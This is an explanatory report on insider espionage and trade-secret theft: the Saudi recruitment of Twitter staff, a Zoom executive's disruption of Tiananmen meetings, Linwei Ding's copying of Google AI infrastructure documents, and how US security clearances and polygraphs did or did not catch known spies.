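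The affidavit traces no payments to Alzabarah like those to Abouammo. In June he drafted a note asking whether an announced Saudi reward "applies to us", after reports of a $1.9 million reward for information that would prevent terrorist attacks. In July he wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future, and complained that others had taken the credit for his work. He seems to have wanted a job more than a payment. Within a month of his return to Saudi Arabia, he was using an email address at Binasaker's foundation and working on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

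### How Twitter found out, and how he left

Western officials warned Twitter in late 2015 that Alzabarah was working with Saudi intelligence, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018). Nothing in the public account suggests that Twitter's own monitoring had caught him.

Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December. He admitted opening accounts without permission but said he had done it out of curiosity. They put him on leave, took his laptop and had him escorted out of the building.

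Alzabarah left at about 4.29 p.m. and called Almutairi a minute later. That evening an associate picked him up and drove him around the neighbourhood, and during the drive the associate's phone was used to call Binasaker. Shortly after midnight the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles called Alzabarah and spoke to him for three minutes. At about 7 a.m. Alzabarah boarded a flight with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email while in the air.

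FBI agents were watching Alzabarah that evening, but prosecutors did not charge him until November 2019. Twitter's managers had protected users by taking away his access, but they had also told him he was under suspicion while he still had a passport and friends at the consulate. Engadget reported that Twitter's inquiry found no evidence that he had given data to the Saudis. The company could see which accounts he had opened, but the FBI needed court orders to read his private notes and Binasaker's email.

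### Did their jobs require this access?

According to the FBI's affidavit, neither man's duties required him to see users' private information. This is clearest for Alzabarah, whose job was to keep the site running. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah might have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address. That is, he may have kept a permission from before the company tightened its rules.

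Abouammo's position was less clear. His former supervisor agreed that he had no business reason to open users' account information. But trial evidence, which the judge summarised in an order reprinted with the Ninth Circuit's opinion, showed that Twitter had deliberately given Profile Viewer to media managers, who used it to assess requests for verification and complaints about abuse or impersonation. They could not approve such requests themselves and only passed them to another team.

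Abouammo's lawyers argued that his lookups were therefore ordinary work. They pointed out that Profile Viewer displayed the private details whenever anyone opened a profile, so the logs could not prove that he had read them. Their argument is reasonable for a single lookup, but it does not explain why he returned to @mujtahidd on seven days, or why he opened the impersonator's details after Twitter had suspended the account.

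Twitter could have let its media managers check complaints without showing them phone numbers, but it did not expect governments to target these employees. A former colleague of Abouammo told BuzzFeed News that nobody had warned the team that outsiders might approach or intimidate them to get information. Another said that American, British and Israeli security agencies had also pressed staff for private data.

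### Abouammo's conviction and appeals

FBI agents visited Abouammo in Seattle on 20 October 2018, the day *The New York Times* published its article on Alzabarah. He told them that the watch was "plasticky" and worth about $500. When they asked for proof of his consulting work, he went upstairs and, about half an hour later, emailed them an invoice. The file's creation time showed that he had made it while they waited.

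In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him of five other fraud charges. Under the law on foreign agents, which dates from the Espionage Act of 1917, prosecutors have to prove that a defendant acted in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. They do not need to show that the defendant passed on classified information.

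The fraud charge applied only if Abouammo had taken property. His lawyers argued that nobody owns a person's email address, but the judge compared Twitter's user data to a customer list, which belongs to the employer under California law.

Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because the trial court had calculated the victims' loss by an outdated measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025 while still appealing, the Star-Telegram reported.

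On 11 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Abouammo in *Abouammo v. United States*, but only on the charge of falsifying an invoice. Prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco because the FBI investigation was based there. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the crime consisted only of falsifying the document, which he did at home in Seattle, so that charge should have been tried there. The court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. It did not question the finding that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

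### What happened to the dissidents?

At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified about her brother, a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia who had posted satire on Twitter. She said the authorities had detained him because of the account, kept him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. He went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and has since disappeared. Fang's *Twitter downplayed Saudi spy infiltration* names Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan among the Saudis whose torture has been linked to the spying.

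It is harder to show that a particular lookup led to a particular arrest. The full list of accounts was not public when BuzzFeed News investigated, and the Saudi authorities could also identify people through Twitter's emergency disclosures, informers or hacking. @mujtahidd's account was broken into in September 2015, and Alzabarah had opened its details on the day the break-in was reported and the day before. The timing is suspicious, but the FBI does not accuse him of the break-in in its affidavit.

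Twitter sent safety alerts to dozens of the account holders. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident with asylum in Canada, received an email in February 2016 that blamed a "bug" for exposing his email address and phone number. He told BuzzFeed News that this was the closest Twitter came to telling him about Alzabarah. Someone warned about a government rather than a bug might move house or contact relatives instead of just changing a password. Abdulaziz sued Twitter, alleging inadequate disclosure, which the company disputed. Mealey's *9th Circuit Denies Saudi Dissident Rehearing Over Hacked Twitter Account* (2024) reported that another ruling, on a Saudi dissident's negligence claims, also left Twitter free of liability.

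### Recruiting an employee or placing one

The Saudis began recruiting Abouammo and Alzabarah after both had worked at Twitter for months, and no public evidence suggests that Saudi Arabia sent either man to the company. A background check in 2013 would therefore have found little. To catch an employee recruited after hiring, a company has to notice a change in someone it already trusts.

Placing an agent means getting someone who already has a relationship with a foreign government hired, as Cuba may have done with Ana Montes. Hiring checks have at least a chance of finding that relationship because it predates the job. They are much less useful if the government makes the company hire its agent as a condition of doing business.

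In July 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from 2020 to 2022, submitted a complaint to American regulators and the Justice Department, alleging that the company had allowed foreign governments' agents onto its payroll. His main example was India, whose government he said had forced Twitter to hire its agents. In September he told a Senate committee that the FBI had warned Twitter about at least one Chinese agent on its staff.

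Twitter said it dismissed Zatko for poor leadership and performance, and called his complaint a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies. Zatko said it dismissed him for raising security problems with executives and the board. His claims about agents placed at Twitter remain allegations. Abouammo's conviction does not confirm them, because a government recruited him when he was already an employee. Chen summarised the complaint when he refused Abouammo a new trial in December 2022.

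Zatko also alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees could access live systems and user data, and that nobody logged what engineers did there. This is hard to reconcile with the FBI's statement that, since December 2015, Twitter had restricted user information to staff who needed it. Both could be true if Twitter had restricted Profile Viewer but left the underlying systems open. Profile Viewer kept records, which let prosecutors count Abouammo's lookups, but an engineer who could reach the data without it might have left no such record.

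### Jin and pressure through a local office

A government may not need to recruit or place anybody at a company that already employs staff within the government's reach. Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, worked in China for the American video-meeting company Zoom. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, he was the company's main contact with the Chinese police and intelligence services, and his job included giving the authorities information about users and looking for meetings that China considered illegal. The charges do not name the company, but Zoom confirmed that Jin was its former executive, according to Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020).

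In December 2020 prosecutors charged Jin with conspiring to harass people and misuse their identities. They alleged that in May and June of that year he and others had shut down at least four meetings about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. People in the United States had organised most of the meetings, and Zoom hosted them on American servers.

Jin needed to give his American colleagues a reason to end the meetings other than Beijing's dislike of them. Prosecutors alleged that his associates created accounts in dissidents' names and used them to fake evidence of terrorism, incitement and child abuse. One fake profile showed a masked person with a flag like that of the Islamic State group. Jin then used the resulting complaints to persuade executives in the United States, and asked a senior employee there to end the meetings and suspend the accounts. A second person was involved in the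 decision, but relied on evidence that Jin had supplied.

In addition to the lost meetings, the Chinese authorities allegedly used information from Jin to detain at least one person who had planned to speak, and visited a participant's family to demand that the participant stop criticising the government. A later complaint added nine defendants, including six police officers and two internet regulators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee* dates the campaign to 2018, when Jin began trying to block a dissident in New York. At one point he had the dissident's meetings moved to a server with known delays, which would have looked like a technical fault.

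Zoom dismissed Jin and put several other employees on leave while it investigated, according to TechTarget. Its inquiry found that he had shut down several meetings and accounts, NBC New York reported. No court has tested the criminal charges, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecutors called Jin a willing participant, but an employee in China would have found it hard to refuse the police. Zoom, however, could decide whether somebody in that position should have any influence over meetings in New York.

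### Small lookups and ordinary work

The Saudis paid Abouammo $300,000, and prosecutors' case concerned the details of two accounts. A limit on downloads might have slowed Manning and Snowden, but it would have made no difference to Abouammo, because an email address and a phone number are short enough to memorize or send in a text message.

A simple count should have exposed Alzabarah's 5,502 lookups in one day, but his other lookups were few enough to be hard to distinguish from those of colleagues who had good reasons to use the same tools. Some of the most useful information he allegedly supplied came from the four accounts he opened on 6 June.

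Other signs of misuse did not depend on how many accounts an employee opened. Alzabarah kept opening accounts from Saudi Arabia in the summer of 2015, while Twitter listed him as on leave. He and Abouammo, who worked in different departments, opened @mujtahidd's details on at least 16 days between them. A reviewer might have questioned this after checking which accounts were opened repeatedly, but would have missed it by checking only how many accounts each employee opened. Twitter could also have required staff to link each lookup to a request or complaint. Abouammo might still have found a pretext, since Binasaker, who wanted the accounts opened, was sending him complaints about them.

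## How do engineers take trade secrets from technology firms?

An engineer who wants to rebuild an employer's product somewhere else needs drawings, source code or design documents, often thousands of pages of them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied about 14,000 pages from its internal network while he was looking for work in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

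### Ding's second career

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and Ding's job was to make one type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), run efficiently. He was allowed to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines that held them and the software that coordinated them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

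In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies from 2021 to early 2022. One turned him down for having too little experience with GPUs. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. He first uploaded Google documents on 21 May, according to The Wire China, which drew on the trial evidence. In June, Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He accepted but kept his job at Google.

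Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022, meeting investors for Rongshu. ChatGPT came out during that trip, and he and Yuan began planning a supercomputer for training language models. In April 2023 several private investment firms turned them down, one because it wanted more technical detail. Ding resigned from Rongshu that month. By the end of May he was running his own company, Zhisuan, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in startups and trains their founders.

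Prosecutors said that Ding's application named a Google vice president as a referee and gave an email address that Ding had set up himself. The vice president had never met him. The day before MiraclePlus was due to call the referee, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that his company could copy and improve Google's computing platform. He had not told Google about either company.

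### From a notes app to a personal account

Ding copied Google's documents without special software or administrator rights. He opened a document on the company's intranet and pasted its text, or a screenshot of it, into the Notes app on his work laptop. He then saved the note as a PDF and uploaded it to his personal Google Drive.

Using the app made the uploads harder to detect because it produced new files. Google's monitoring software looked for identifying details in uploads, such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from. Matt Linton, a Google security specialist, testified that copying and pasting had removed these details. The software that tracked uploads and downloads also recorded six million events a day, which made a suspicious file hard to pick out among the many harmless ones. Ding's files did not look suspicious individually, but the number of them might have,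 since he uploaded 129 on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months.

The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train its AI models. The hardware included the tensor processing unit (Google's own AI chip), its GPU systems, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The software makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment included model weights.

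Published counts of what Ding took range from 105 to 14,000, mostly because they measure different things:

- The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files. The second, in February 2025, raised this to more than 1,000.
- At trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reported.
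- Prosecutors argued that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets. These ran to 2,425 pages, which is the source of the "more than two thousand pages" in official statements.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) cites 14,000 files, but that is almost certainly the number of pages.

### What Google missed in December 2023

Google had a chance to catch Ding three weeks before it did. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files held information about its employees, so security staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

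A Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, and Fuller noticed that the room was very dark. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything that belonged to Google, and Fuller closed the case. The earlier uploads were still in the first account, and Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer later that month.

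Google's records also showed Ding in two countries at once. He had given his badge to his intern and asked her to scan it occasionally, which she did on 4, 6 and 8 December. According to the indictment, Google had an alert for such mismatches, an "Impossible Location Signal" that compares badge scans with a computer's location. The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag this one. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023, so the badge records were already unreliable.

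Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, somebody outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Security staff cut off his network access within an hour, searched his past activity and found the uploads, which had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted the PDFs from his laptop. Google locked the laptop about half an hour later. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

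Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's handling of the case "horrific". That is harsh as a judgment of Google's failure to notice the 2022 uploads, which Ding had disguised, but fairer as a judgment of the December inquiry. Fuller was already investigating Ding for sending company files to a private account, yet accepted his word that there was nothing else.

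### Were the documents really secret?

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that he was at worst a bad employee. They said the notes were for his own use, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. The prosecution's experts replied that the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of the design work.

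The defence also argued that Google had not taken the reasonable measures to protect its secrets that the law requires. According to the indictment, Google restricted these secrets to employees whose work related to them. But Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the defence told the jury more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, one item marked confidential was a cartoon, and Google had published some of the information in patents.

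The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after about three hours, so it accepted that Google had done enough to protect its secrets under the law. A security team should set itself a higher standard, because a document that 160,000 people can open may still be a trade secret, but its owner will struggle to notice when one of them reads it without a reason to.

In August 2022, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knows is not once they have left the job. He was partly right. Engineers may use their general skills at a new employer, but a specific secret remains protected even if they have memorized it.

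### Why did the judge throw out the espionage convictions?

Ding faced seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of document. Both offences require a theft, but prosecutors must prove a different state of mind for each. For trade secret theft, which carries up to 10 years per count, the thief must have meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or known that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years per count, the thief must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls.

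In some ways economic espionage is the easier of the two to prove. Before the trial, Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss those charges on the grounds that no government had sponsored the theft or received the documents. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that Chhabria refused, ruling that the law requires neither. The benefit can also be strategic or reputational rather than economic. But Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help China, rather than to help himself through an opportunity that China offered.

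After the verdict, the dispute was about timing. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese state came from that autumn. In November, Ding met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials at a development zone in Chongqing, and gave his staff a presentation citing national AI policies. In December he applied to a government talent programme, writing that his product would help China build computing power to match the rest of the world. An internal company memo about selling to government agencies and universities was dated 14 December.

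Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. They also pointed to his downloads in December 2023, when he was clearly courting such customers. Chhabria did not see how moving files that Ding had already stolen could be a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*. He also said that prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as a new theft.

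On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, finding that no rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have ties to the government, and nothing showed that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. By late 2023 he had only formed an intention "to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

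The history of Ding's businesses supports the judge's view. When the uploads began, he was hoping for a job at a privacy software company, and when they ended, he and Yuan were still pitching to private investors. If he already planned to serve the state in May 2022, he changed both product and company before any evidence of that plan appeared.

Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer, also argued on appeal that the evidence was insufficient, but the Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions (Graber, 2011, *United States v. Chung*). Chinese officials had sent Chung lists of the technical information they wanted, whereas prosecutors had no similar evidence against Ding.

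In June, however, Chhabria had upheld those seven theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000, plus a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

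Other engineers have received much longer prison terms for the same offence. Chenguang Gong moved more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, including some on technology for detecting missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months, the US Department of Justice announced.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It had first applied this 2023 law in February 2026, against the Russian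 broker Operation Zero and its owner, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

The sanctions are hard to reconcile with the trial, where prosecutors presented MiraclePlus as a victim of Ding's deception, which included a fake referee. But the sanctions are not evidence that MiraclePlus knew the technology was stolen, because the 2023 law covers those who benefit from a significant theft as well as those who take part in one, and the department does not have to prove its case to a jury.

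### Waymo, Apple, American Superconductor and TSMC

Anthony Levandowski led engineers on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files. He left in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that summer. Waymo grew more suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and received an 18-month sentence in August 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him the following January.

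Xiaolang Zhang worked on Apple's secret car project. In April 2018, at the end of his paternity leave, he met his manager and said he was resigning and would join Xiaopeng Motors, a Chinese maker of electric cars. The manager thought he was evasive and alerted security staff. They found that his downloads had surged in the days before the meeting, and that cameras had filmed him taking hardware out of the building while he was on leave. FBI agents arrested him that July at San Jose airport as he was about to leave for China. He pleaded guilty in 2022.

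Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer in Austria, worked for American Superconductor, which made control systems for wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, offered him a job, and he gave the firm source code that Sinovel had been paying to use. American Superconductor discovered the theft when its technicians found a turbine in China running software the company had never released. Karabasevic pleaded guilty in an Austrian court that year, and an American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. Because Sinovel no longer needed its supplier after the theft, American Superconductor cut about 700 jobs.

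The chip industry has had similar cases. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the most advanced manufacturing process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The prosecutors alleged that one engineer had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking machines, and persuaded two former colleagues to share details that would help his new employer win orders. TSMC said its routine monitoring detected the activity. In Arizona, an Israeli citizen pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

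### Copying before leaving

An outside offer or a planned new venture motivated all the thefts by Ding, Levandowski, Zhang and Karabasevic. Employers are usually the last to learn of an offer, so it is a poor warning sign. Copying shows up in records, but its timing varies. Levandowski and Zhang took files in their last weeks at work, so a review of their final month would have found the theft. A review of Ding's final month would have missed most of what he took, because he finished the main uploads eight months before he resigned. Google's logs went back far enough to show those uploads, and its staff found them quickly once they searched the whole period.

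Engineers also commonly move files to personal accounts or devices. Ding uploaded files to his own Google Drive, a service that Google's employees use all day, and Levandowski copied his to a laptop and then a memory card. Unlike Robert Hanssen, who left packages for his Russian contacts, these men could store the material privately and decide later what to do with it. That helps explain why prosecutors found it so hard to prove what Ding intended in 2022.

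Discovery often depended on luck. Levandowski might have gone undetected if the supplier had typed the right address, and Ding might have if nobody had mentioned his presentation in Beijing. That presentation drew attention to the theft. An engineer who took the same documents to a competitor and used them discreetly would be much harder to find. Apple and TSMC did better because their staff followed up an odd resignation or an unusual pattern of access. The AI developer xAI has made similar accusations against a former engineer.

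### Xiaoxing Xi and the China Initiative

Prosecutors have also accused people who stole nothing. In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia. The government claimed that he had broken a signed promise of secrecy by sharing the design of a patented laboratory device with contacts in China in return for prestigious posts. Xi put up his house as security for bail. BC Law Magazine's *The China Syndrome* (2017) describes how his university suspended him and took away his title as head of department, and how colleagues began to avoid him. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, after physicists, including one of the device's inventors, explained that his emails concerned a different device. As with Brian Kelley at the CIA, investigators had mistaken innocent behaviour for guilt, but in Xi's case an independent physicist could have corrected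 them before the arrest.

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China. It soon extended to academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations on American research grant applications. One was Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee. His first trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on all charges, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). *MIT Technology Review* calculated that December that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage, and that courts had so far convicted about a quarter of the defendants. Many cases were still open, so the final conviction rate was bound to be higher.

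The programme's defenders answer that it followed the evidence. The Justice Department said about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The initiative's successes included the 2021 conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, for plotting to steal aircraft engine technology. When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no sign of bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that the name had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people of Chinese descent differently. The judge threw out the espionage counts against Ding six months after FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, cited his conviction as an example of a continuing Chinese effort to exploit American advances in AI.

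The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on what prosecutors alleged and depends on where they chose to look. It also doesn't measure how likely an individual engineer is to steal. Xu's case does establish that Chinese intelligence officers target technology firms. The initiative's poor record came mostly from its cases against academics, whom prosecutors often accused of lying on forms rather than stealing anything.

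Ding's case also raised suspicion of bias. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding with economic espionage had another country been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The theft charges raised less difficulty because they depended on what Ding had copied and whom he meant to enrich. They would also have applied if he had founded his company in California, as Levandowski did.

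## What can security clearances and polygraphs detect?

Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all held Top Secret clearances when they took secrets. The government had investigated all of them, and several had also taken a polygraph, in which an examiner measures heart rate and other bodily responses to judge whether someone is lying. Investigators look mainly for debts, heavy drinking, foreign ties and past misconduct. These factors may make someone more likely to betray an employer, but most people who have them never betray one, and some spies have none of them.

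### How officials decide on a clearance

A federal agency has to sponsor each candidate for an American security clearance and usually makes the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*. The candidate receives a conditional job offer, fills in a questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Officials do a first screening, which can lead to an interim clearance, and then investigate the candidate's background. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 per cent of these investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) from GAO, Congress's audit office. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA can investigate their own people.

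An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings under 13 guidelines. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* lists them:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computer systems

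Adjudicators consider all the reliable information they have about a person, good and bad, and decide whether he or she is "an acceptable security risk", rather than adding up a score. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls this the whole-person concept. Adjudicators are also supposed to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The two rules can conflict, because an adjudicator who looks at a whole life can usually find something good to set against a worrying fact.

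About 80 per cent of new staff start work before the full vetting process ends, based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. This estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. It comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, published by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the vetting system.

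### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Until recently, officials typically reinvestigated cleared people about every five years. Someone who fell into debt a month after one investigation might go unnoticed until the next, unless somebody reported it. Under continuous vetting, computers keep checking government and public records, and an alert about something such as a crime leads to further investigation.

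The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018. The national security workforce is now enrolled in continuous vetting. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*.

The GAO reported that about 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or a sensitive post in October 2022. Far fewer have access to classified material. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, put the defence department's total at about 5.5 million eligible people early in the 2026 fiscal year, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access. The department's count includes people who have left but are still eligible, and omits four of its intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the DIA.

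New clearances take a long time. ClearanceJobs reported that an initial Top Secret clearance for contractors' staff took an average of 243 days in April to June 2026: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026), gives a government-wide Top Secret average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. That average is not comparable with the 243 days because it left out the slowest tenth of cases.

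The government's own figures are inconsistent. One of the council's two reports for April to June 2026 puts DCSA's pending investigations at 121,000, and the other puts them at more than 152,000. When the GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had supplied in 2024, it found 63 per cent inaccurate or incomplete. The delays are long, but these numbers make it hard to tell how quickly they are changing.

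Continuous vetting has created a new backlog. Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. A year later, the number of alert cases waiting for DCSA's investigators rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Contractors complained to DCSA that it gave no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that some of the people flagged were still working in trusted positions. Other agencies seem to cope better. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter and reviewed them in an average of 13 days, according to ExecutiveGov.

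The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Officials have moved the completion date for the whole reform from 2026 to 2028. One cause of the delay is a new computer system for background investigations, which the defence department first promised for 2019. By 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion on that system and the old ones it was meant to replace, and Czyz reported that the department expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

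### What vetting found in the known cases

| Insider | Vetting record | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | Passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 | Spied for Moscow from April 1985 |
| Hanssen | The FBI never gave him a polygraph before his arrest | Spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 |
| Montes | Passed a polygraph in 1994 | Agreed to work for Cuba in 1984 |
| Manning | Kept her clearance although superiors knew of emotional problems | Began copying military reports in late 2009 |
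| Snowden | Passed polygraphs in 2005 and 2012; a 2011 reinvestigation found nothing negative | Began mass copying in July 2012 |
| Teixeira | Received a clearance despite negative information | Began posting secrets in about February 2022 |

Sometimes investigators have almost nothing to find when a person is hired. When Montes joined the DIA, she had already agreed to help Cuba and had secretly visited the island. But she had no history of misconduct, and an ordinary check of records and references was unlikely to uncover the trip.

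Snowden's first investigation, in 2005, also turned up little. A University of Maryland research centre had sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance so that he could work there as a security guard. The one negative item the House Intelligence Committee found was that a woman who knew him advised against giving him access to secrets. He had since seen a counsellor, who recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. Few adjudicators would have refused him a clearance on that evidence.

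In other cases, officials had a warning and discounted it. Manning's superiors knew about her emotional problems, including outbursts at work, but left her access in place. Adjudicators knew of warning signs in Teixeira's history but cleared him, and his supervisors didn't know that history when they had to decide how to interpret his reading of classified material.

The CIA added a warning to Snowden's record only after the NSA had approved him for contract work, and the NSA did not learn of it. His CIA supervisor had recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about six months. In early 2009, while still at the CIA, he applied to work for an NSA contractor. NSA security staff looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database on 31 March, saw nothing negative and approved him on 7 April. He resigned from the CIA on 16 April, and the CIA updated his record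 four days later.

When Dell, Snowden's employer, tried to move him to a CIA contract in 2010, the CIA refused him access because of its own entry on him, and Dell eventually gave him a job that needed no clearance. Yet the private firm that reinvestigated him for the government reported nothing negative in May 2011. Its investigators had not confirmed his time at the CIA, spoken to his supervisors there, or interviewed any character references beyond the two he listed, his mother and his girlfriend. In early 2012 his polygraph for the Hawaii job was inconclusive, and he passed on a second attempt.

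The NSA could have learned what the CIA knew about Snowden from a competent reinvestigation. It is less certain that the NSA would then have turned him away, and the committee did not claim that it would have. The public parts of his CIA record describe a technician who argued with managers and ignored instructions, but agencies employ many difficult people who never leak anything.

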